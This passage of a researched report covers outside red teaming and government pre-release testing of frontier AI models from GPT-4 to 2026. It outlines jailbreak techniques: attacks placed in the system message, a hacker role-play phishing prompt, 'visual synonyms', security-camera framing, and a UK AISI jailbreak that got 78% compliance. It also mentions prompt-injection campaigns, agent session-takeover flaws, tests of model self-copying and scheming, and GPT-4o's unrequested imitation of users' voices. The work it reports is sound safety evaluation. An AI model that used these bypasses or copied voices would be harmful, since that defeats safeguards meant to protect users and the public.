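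In the clearest example of a finding that led to a fix, an expert got an early version of GPT-4 to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company then collected more data to train the model to refuse such requests, and the launch version refused the same prompt. OpenAI had documented few of its changes to DALL·E 2 this precisely.

OpenAI also used testers' prompts in a broader training process that rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests that OpenAI knew were harmful and answering ones it knew were safe. OpenAI wrote rubrics that distinguished, for example, a clear refusal from an evasive one and a safe answer from a harmful one. A separate GPT-4 classifier used the rubrics to grade the model's responses, and the grades became part of the reward. Most of the prompts came from users who had consented to this use of their data, and the rest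 came from several other sources, including the red team.

GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard set of prompts designed to elicit toxic text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These large improvements reflect everything OpenAI did between the two models, not only the outside experts' work.

OpenAI also recruited outside forecasters with strong track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 might speed up the race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI published the forecast but did not report any decision to wait.

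### What still worked afterwards

OpenAI admitted that users could still jailbreak the launch version. One of the most effective methods was to put the attack in the system message, the instructions that set the model's behaviour before a conversation begins. Some of OpenAI's own before-and-after examples were also unconvincing. When asked to rephrase an expression of hatred for Jews so that Twitter would not remove it, the early model suggested euphemisms, while the launch version wrote a more formal statement of dislike.

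A phishing prompt that Labenz had submitted to OpenAI as a tester, in the required format, also kept working. It told GPT-4 to act as a hacker and extract personal information from someone without arousing suspicion, or else go to jail. He retried it on every new version of GPT-4 and reported each result to OpenAI. The model complied until GPT-4 Turbo, which appeared in November 2023 and refused the original prompt but complied with a subtler one.

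This is only one prompt, and Labenz thinks OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for giving it low priority. But according to the system card, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, and this one was blatantly malicious. OpenAI could have added the prompt to a set of automatic tests run before each release. Either it did not, or it released several versions that failed.

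### Bing and the limits of red teaming

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI published any of these findings. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 and confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4, customised for search. Within days of the preview, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats.

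For five weeks after Bing's preview opened in early February, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, was offering a version of GPT-4 to the public while OpenAI was still preparing the model for a safer launch. Microsoft's own red team had tested Bing, but OpenAI tested its launch version of GPT-4 more than a month after the preview opened. Anything OpenAI's outside experts found after early February came too late for Bing's first users, who also had no system card describing the model's known weaknesses.

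Several testers thought even a well-run red team would leave much undone. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist with crimes, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people use them in the real world. She wanted a public register of incidents involving language models, like those for cybersecurity and consumer fraud.

Aviv Ovadya, a tester who studies AI's effects on society and democracy, approved of OpenAI's use of outside experts but argued in a March 2023 essay for *Wired* that red teaming alone was not enough. He proposed adding "violet teaming", in which people identify how a system could harm an institution or a public good and then use the same system to build defences. For instance, if GPT-4 made it easy to flood a public consultation with fake comments, a violet team might use GPT-4 to help officials detect them.

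The defences Ovadya proposed could also work against other companies' models. Training GPT-4 to refuse a request does not protect people from a model without the same safeguards, and by late 2023 Labenz was pointing out that uncensored versions of Llama 2, a model anyone could download from Meta, would write the same phishing messages. But defences take time to build, and the institutions that need them may have neither early access to the model nor the money to prepare. Even if OpenAI fixed its own model before launch, it could not prepare every school, court or election office that the launch would affect.

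## GPT-4o and the standing network of testers, 2023 to 2024

For DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, OpenAI put together a new group of outside testers each time. On 19 September 2023, the company announced a permanent pool, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). OpenAI contrasted it with the "one-off engagements" it had arranged before earlier launches. Members would be on call to test models and products at any stage of development, and could discuss methods and findings with one another between projects.

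### Joining the network

Experts from any country could apply until 1 December 2023, and OpenAI selected members as applications came in. The call listed 26 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology, child safety and finance. Applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI preferred a mix of countries and languages, which was a reasonable response to the mostly Western make-up of the group that tested GPT-4. An open call could also reach people OpenAI's staff would not have thought to invite.

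OpenAI promised to pay members for their time on projects, though the call gave no rate, and it did not promise regular work. Staff would pick members for each project and favour new perspectives in later ones, so a member might contribute as little as five hours in a year. The GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed had each spent longer than that on a single model.

Members worked under non-disclosure agreements. Their projects could stay confidential indefinitely, though members could still publish their other research. OpenAI noted that it had published many red-teaming findings, but under these terms it decided which findings to publish.

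A standing pool saves recruiting time before a launch, and members who return can improve with practice. This might have helped with Labenz's complaint that most GPT-4 testers did not know how to prompt a model, although five hours a year allows little practice. OpenAI still chose who tested what. The call also offered members no way to raise a concern beyond the staff who ran a project, which Labenz had lacked too.

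A month before the announcement, attendees at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, took turns attacking language models from several companies. Ahmad and colleagues mention public challenges of this kind as another setting for red teaming, and cite a report on the event by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. Participants did not have to be selected by a company, so the event could draw on many more people than a vetted network. But they were attacking existing models, so their findings could improve later versions but could not delay a launch. A company is unlikely to show an unreleased model to a convention crowd, because it cannot expect so many people to keep it secret. Network members could see such models early because they had signed agreements limiting what they could tell anyone.

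### DALL·E 3: from a tester's prompt to a filter

DALL·E 3 came too soon for the network to test. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) appeared on 3 October, two weeks after the call for applications. It thanks 16 testers by name, including Lauren Kahn, who had also tested GPT-4. The testers used the model through the API and inside ChatGPT, where GPT-4 rewrites each user's request before passing it to the image generator.

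According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand the testers' prompts into automated tests. For example, testers had found that they could get DALL·E 3 to draw recognisable public figures by hinting at who they were instead of naming them. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures, such as LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby. It ran them through DALL·E 3, used a classifier to find the pictures with faces, had GPT-4 identify the faces, and had people review the results. With the early version of DALL·E 3, 2.5% of the pictures showed a public figure.

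OpenAI then expanded its list of blocked names, trained ChatGPT to refuse more of these requests, and added a filter that removed pictures of public figures after the system had made them. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, for example replacing "LeBron James" with "a professional basketball player". At launch, none of the 500 prompts produced a public figure. OpenAI also tried 500 early users' prompts that it considered likely to cause trouble, and about 0.7% still did.

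The testers deserve only part of the credit for these changes, because OpenAI says it based them on more than 100,000 requests from early users and that the testers' results were consistent with them. OpenAI also says its evaluation prompts came from early users and GPT-4, and does not mention the testers' prompts as a source. Both accounts can be true if GPT-4 worked from the testers' examples, as Ahmad and colleagues describe, but OpenAI does not confirm that it did so for the 500 prompts about public figures.

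The filter for sexual images developed in a similar way. Testing showed that people could get around prompt filters with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI therefore built a filter that examined the finished picture. Early versions overlooked pictures in which only a small area was offensive, so OpenAI pasted pieces of sexual images into harmless ones and trained the filter on the results. It also had the filter check three overlapping parts of each picture. On a set of 64 difficult images, the number the filter caught rose from 1 to 50.

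OpenAI also measured how well the filter separated sexual images from harmless ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. The first version scored 98.4 on a set labelled as red-team data, and the improved version scored 98.8. On pictures from early users, the score rose from 63.7 to 85.1. The red-team set alone would have given OpenAI little reason to keep working on the filter, because it didn't show how much the filter was missing on early users' pictures.

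Other findings led to less action. Testers found that asking for grainy security-camera footage could get around refusals and make invented events more believable. OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for this technique and listed monitoring photorealistic images as future work.

### GPT-4o's four phases

GPT-4o accepts text, sound, images and video, and can reply in speech fast enough for ordinary conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers tested it between early March and late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. OpenAI divided the work into four phases.

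| Phase | Testers | Version | What testers could do | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Send speech and text; get one reply in speech or text | OpenAI's internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Send images as well; hold longer conversations | OpenAI's internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Get images back as well as speech and text | OpenAI's internal tool |
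| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Talk to the model in real time and show it video | ChatGPT's voice mode on the iPhone, with the internal tool for reviewing conversations |

The numbers of testers in each phase add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one. Testers in the later phases could check whether safeguards worked on problems found earlier, and the last group used the product much as a customer would. This was a clear improvement on the GPT-4 programme, which had no reported outside test of the launch version.

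OpenAI does not say how many of the testers belonged to the network, but the fields of expertise it lists for them match the 26 fields in the network's call, in the same order. The match suggests that OpenAI drew heavily on the network, but it could also mean that the list simply repeats the options on an application form. OpenAI's description of the campaign does not include the testers' hours or pay.

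The campaign was pre-deployment testing for only part of the product. OpenAI released GPT-4o with text replies only in May, more than a month before the testers finished. Voice reached a limited group of users after the campaign had ended. Problems that testers found with speech in June could therefore still influence its release, but text was already public by then. OpenAI says it found no risks in text and images beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

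The testers got the model to repeat false information and invent conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional delivery would make these more convincing. They also found that it spoke some languages with a foreign accent. Both the testers and OpenAI's staff saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that its remedies for such problems were at an early stage or still in development.

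OpenAI had more success with questions about the speaker in a recording, such as who was talking or how intelligent the person was. The early version of the model correctly refused to identify a voice 83% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version. For guesses about personal traits, the share of appropriate answers rose from 60% to 84%.

### The copied voice

The campaign's best-known discovery was that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying, without being asked to. Ahmad and colleagues credit the red teaming with uncovering this behaviour, which OpenAI describes as rare.

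A model that can copy a voice from a short recording could help a criminal impersonate someone, a risk OpenAI already knew about from Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator. But it is also a problem if the model suddenly starts speaking in the user's own voice, even when nobody is committing fraud. Ahmad and colleagues point out that users expect the assistant to keep the voice they chose.

OpenAI's standard tests would probably have missed the voice imitation. To reuse its existing evaluations, OpenAI converted written questions into speech, played them to GPT-4o and usually graded a transcript of the reply, which would look the same whatever voice the model used. The testers noticed the imitation because they were listening, which makes this a strong example of why people should explore a new ability before anyone relies on old tests.

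OpenAI responded with two safeguards. During training, it gave the model examples of ideal replies in preset voices it had created with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the model's speech in real time. If the voice does not match the one the user selected, the system ends the conversation.

In OpenAI's tests, this classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice. The tests included recordings of people, other preset voices and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. About 4% of the classifier's alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the system ended more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English.

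The perfect score warrants some caution, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not report how many clips it used. The model could still start to imitate a user, and OpenAI relied on the classifier to stop it. Even so, the outsiders' contribution is far clearer here than it was for most of the changes in DALL·E 2 or GPT-4, because OpenAI published the finding, the remedy and a measure of how well the remedy worked.

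Ahmad and colleagues say the range of voices and accents in the testers' recordings also helped OpenAI create tests of whether GPT-4o treats speakers differently. The model answered questions slightly less well for a varied group of human voices than for OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 27 human voices all spoke English, so the result provides little evidence about most of the 45 languages the testers spoke.

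### One week for the internal tests

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed some of GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date in May. Three unnamed people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

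These were OpenAI's internal tests under its Preparedness Framework, which the company had adopted only months earlier to assess catastrophic risks. They covered cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. The external campaign lasted almost four months, and the *Post* did not report that OpenAI had shortened it. But the two efforts were not completely separate, since the internal team also scheduled human evaluators in several cities.

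A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in a single week. He said this was long enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", and added, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

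The representative also said that in April he had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team had already tested that version and spent the weeks before the launch rehearsing the evaluations. The plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without having to release the newest model, but it would work only if the team recognised a serious problem within the week. The advisers who reviewed the results had also been warned that they would have little time.

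The results make it seem unlikely that testing missed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in every category except persuasion, where written text just reached medium. The model failed all 100 attempts at tasks involving copying itself and acquiring resources. It solved 19% of hacking puzzles meant for high-school students and none of those meant for undergraduates. Even the employees who complained had expected it to pass. Their stronger objection was to the procedure, because OpenAI had planned the celebration before it had the evidence, and a more capable model might not leave such a wide margin for error.

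Outsiders could not fill the gap before the launch. METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for dangerous autonomy and scheming only after OpenAI had released the text version. Red teamers were already at work, but their search for harmful conversations could not replace a planned series of tests with thresholds.

### The network after 2024

OpenAI used external red teamers again for its video generator, Sora. Its early testers included artists who later publicly protested their treatment. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers had done over 5,000 hours of work, or roughly 12 hours each on average. It did not say how many of them came from the network.

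Some of that work was more structured than the testing of GPT-4o. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get the models to help plan violent attacks. They compared answers from GPT-5's reasoning version and the older o3 without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's safer 65% of the time. In another, two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI considered 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before release and left other risks for later.

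OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) mentions the network by name. Members tried to produce forbidden videos, upload forbidden material and get around the safeguards. In response, OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. It also turned thousands of red-team prompts into an automated test, much as it had for DALL·E 3. In that test, Sora 2's safeguards blocked between 95% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. OpenAI did not report how many network members took part or for how long.

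OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes automated tests with prompts that the company designed, and a bioweapons expert who checked pictures for dangerous information. It does not mention a group of outside red teamers like the one that tested DALL·E 3. The expert found that some of the new model's pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous, whereas DALL·E 3's testers had seen minimal risk in its scientific diagrams. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological safety policy specifically for images and applied it to all inputs and outputs.

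For GPT-5.5, released the same month, OpenAI asked external experts to break particular safeguards, including those against cyberattacks. It chose prompts that tested the limits of its policy and reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from these campaigns. OpenAI says it continued external red teaming for GPT-6 Astra. It does not identify the testers as members of the network in either account of this cyber testing. Applications had not reopened by November 2026, when OpenAI's page for the network still gave the closing date of 1 December 2023.

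## Government institutes as testers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI chose and paid the members of its red-teaming network and decided what they would test. Government institutes pay their own staff and design their own tests, so they have less reason to be lenient with a developer. But they have needed the developer's permission to see a model before its release. Britain and the United States began asking for that permission in 2023, and the companies gave it voluntarily.

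### From promises to agreements

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME reports that he surprised them by raising the risks of AI, and that they each agreed to let British officials test their latest models before release. A task force modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit would do the testing. Sunak announced the arrangement in June as "early or priority access". The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

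In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made a broader set of voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised internal and external testing of new models before release. A company could keep this promise using outside testers it chose itself, without involving any government.

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Sunak announced there that "like-minded countries and AI companies" had agreed to testing before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding, and it turned out to be voluntary. On 2 November the task force became the AI Safety Institute, or UK AISI, which was to test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches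 new AI Safety Institute*.

At about the same time, the United States created its own institute, US AISI, inside the standards agency NIST. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the two institutes' April 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

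Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. UK AISI became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials, while the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government said it had renegotiated the older agreements.

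### What the law requires

These promises were not legally binding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, but they could do the testing themselves. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring outside tests. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to carry out and document adversarial testing, though they may use their own staff. An accompanying voluntary code of practice also calls for qualified independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when developers look for a suitable evaluator but cannot find one. The Act also lets the EU's AI Office demand access to a model and evaluate it,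 but developers do not have to wait for this evaluation before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they involved third parties. A developer that used no outsiders can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

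Britain's Labour government had promised an AI bill, but by April 2025 a party source was describing it as "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. In the US, Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that provided for AI companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order called the process voluntary and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime, according to a news report from that month, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

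### Waiting for access

UK AISI had access to at least one important model, Google's Gemini Ultra, before its release in early 2024. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had agreed to testing, but that February they were pressing the institute to explain how long tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests.

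In April Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models but had not given UK AISI access to them. It cited four unnamed people close to the matter. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a British test. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

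UK AISI was more positive in 2024, saying it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible if the companies were still negotiating. Clark's objection was also reasonable, because a developer often changes a model until shortly before launch, and a government needs a stable version, a secure connection and enough time to test.

Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Later that year, TIME published *Jade Leung*, Perrigo's profile of one of the institute's leaders. By then, the institute had completed two tests of unreleased models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post on the launch, criticized the access Anthropic had provided and pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn safety filters down or off.

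### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint test with a full public report examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their results on 19 November. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other.

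US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they had access for a "limited period" but don't give the number of days. Their staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They fixed the faults they found, then ran the full tests. For many tasks, they used the model as an agent that could run commands and see the results.

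The institutes compared the upgraded model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some of the American tests, OpenAI's o1-preview. All three were already public, so the comparison could show whether the upgraded model would give a malicious user anything new.

In biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. The model did clearly worse than human experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting protocols and reading figures. It roughly matched them at reading tables and was slightly better at working with DNA and protein sequences when it could use biology software. The test had no questions about weapons, and US AISI thought that studies of people doing real laboratory work with AI help would be more informative. UK AISI also ran biology tests but withheld the results.

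In cybersecurity, UK AISI gave the model 47 challenges, with ten attempts at each. The institute had developed 32 of them privately so that the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. The model solved 90% of the tasks rated suitable for a technical person with no security training, compared with 82% for the older Sonnet. On the 14 tasks for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the older Sonnet, a difference of one task.

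UK AISI also had people help the model with challenges it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one, testers gave the model a strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. This is better evidence of a weakness in the model than the failed automated attempts, which a badly designed agent could have caused.

The safeguards did much worse. UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unmodified jailbreak it had developed for the older one. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt and answered 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The jailbreak barely affected the model's score on difficult science questions, so an attacker would have lost little capability by using it. Another simple attack raised the model's compliance with harmful agent tasks from 13% to 84%.

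US AISI graded how useful the model's responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of responses scored 1, but with each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The grader was a helpful-only version of the same model, because an ordinary model might have refused to process the most harmful responses.

The institutes concluded that determined users could get past the safeguards, and added that other companies' models had the same problem. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, considered both the biology and the safeguard results alarming in its response, *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The safeguard results are more alarming than the biology results. The model was still worse than experts at most of the laboratory questions, but the institutes defeated its refusals with very little effort, and a more capable model with equally weak safeguards would be much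 more dangerous.

The institutes avoided saying whether Anthropic should release the model. They called their findings preliminary and expected ordinary users to find better techniques than the testers had found in the time available. UK AISI also reported that it might have counted some technical faults in its software tests as model failures.

### o1, with a version that did not work properly

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way before its release on 5 December 2024, and published the results on 18 December. They did not test its safeguards, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

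That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. Similarly, ARC Evals had tested versions of GPT-4 that were weaker than the one OpenAI released.

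The table gives the main results for each model beside those of the best comparison model in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
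| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (both) | Failed in most cases | Similar weakness | Not tested | Not tested |

o1's clearest advantage was in cryptography, where it solved three public challenges that none of the other models could. Its low score in software engineering is hard to interpret, because the faulty tool use would have hurt it most in that kind of work.

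Small differences in the table mean little. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice tasks in the first report and 46% in the second, where it was the best of the models compared with o1. The o1 report gives two figures for o1 on these tasks, 46% in its opening summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses the lower figure, which is probably correct.

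The American team had help from other federal agencies, which a private tester would have struggled to get. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology.

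### What the companies did with the results

Anthropic and OpenAI received initial findings before they released these models. Neither the institutes' reports nor NIST's summaries mention any resulting change to a model or launch date. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet even though both institutes had found ways around its safeguards. This was a defensible decision for a model with modest abilities.

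The effects of later tests are better documented. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both institutes attacked several versions of its jailbreak defences before it deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped it strengthen the defences. OpenAI also credits the two institutes with improvements to its products. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and also made fixes after UK AISI attacked the agent's safeguards against biological misuse.

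Most of these accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in looking cooperative, but the flaws and fixes they describe are specific. The speed of the fixes may also explain why testing has seldom delayed a launch, since a company that can repair a problem in a day does not need to postpone the release.

The US government did change model launches in 2026, though apparently by other means. In June, Anthropic withdrew access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a directive from the Commerce Department. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, CNN) reports that OpenAI agreed and that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according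 to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

These restrictions affected the companies far more than anything in the 2024 reports. But reporters attributed them to officials' concerns about the models' abilities, especially in hacking, and did not connect them to a particular CAISI test. The restrictions also came before the promised voluntary process existed, as OpenAI's executives pointed out at the time.

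By August the administration was finalising a security review for closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Models that anyone can download would be exempt, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Officials were also approving the lists of partners who could use the most capable systems early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House described participation as voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

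### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 but did not give the model to UK AISI. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners in the US and abroad.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

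An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was fairly new, since the two institutes had tested Sonnet and o1 together before their release in 2024.

The official said the request concerned the order of testing, with American tests first and British ones later. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Trump was more aggressive, saying "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Citing Politico, it adds that the companies did not object. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access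 to Anthropic's model.

It is less clear how many models UK AISI missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If the institute did not have these models before launch, it could still test them afterwards, as any customer could. It could not do that with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

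On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters, Kommersant and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) all relied on the *Telegraph*, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request, which a British official had confirmed. Butcher called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for international regulation of AI.

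### Public money and political permission

Government testers have two advantages over most private ones. First, they don't need the developer's money. UK AISI, for example, says it has £66 million a year in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. Second, government testers can use classified knowledge, which matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, where a private tester may not know which details are dangerous.

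The published results do not clearly show how much the classified knowledge helped. US AISI relied heavily on public tests that Anthropic and OpenAI could have run themselves, while UK AISI kept its biology findings secret. Secrecy may be justified when a report could help someone make a weapon, but the public then has to trust the institute about the risks where its expertise is most valuable.

Public funding also does not make a tester independent of politics. Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, and their priorities can change quickly. The US and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which called for "open, inclusive and ethical AI", according to Computing. American policy then moved from removing rules on AI developers to deciding who could use their models, within the first two years of one administration.

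UK AISI is in the weaker position because it depends on the goodwill of both foreign companies and their government. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that Google did not give it Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's release in 2025. A British law could require tests of models sold in Britain, but it would do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the US.

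## METR's tests and the shrinking time allowed

METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 under the name ARC Evals, lacks a government's classified knowledge and its influence over developers. Its main contribution to pre-deployment testing is a method for measuring how much a model can do without human help, which it has applied to successive models. The measurement takes at least a week or two, and since 2025 METR has often had about two weeks to do it.

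### How the time horizon works

METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that people have already been timed doing. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs to finish tasks at which the agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

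METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success is

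1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which give a β of about 0.83. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete a one-hour task about 67% of the time and a 4.5-hour task about 36% of the time. Its actual success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

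A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, which is usually much less. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

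A full test takes at least one to two weeks in practice, though its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. METR first has to set up access and choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds it the results. It often has to repair broken tasks and start again, and several people then review any runs that look like cheating.

### What METR received and what it found

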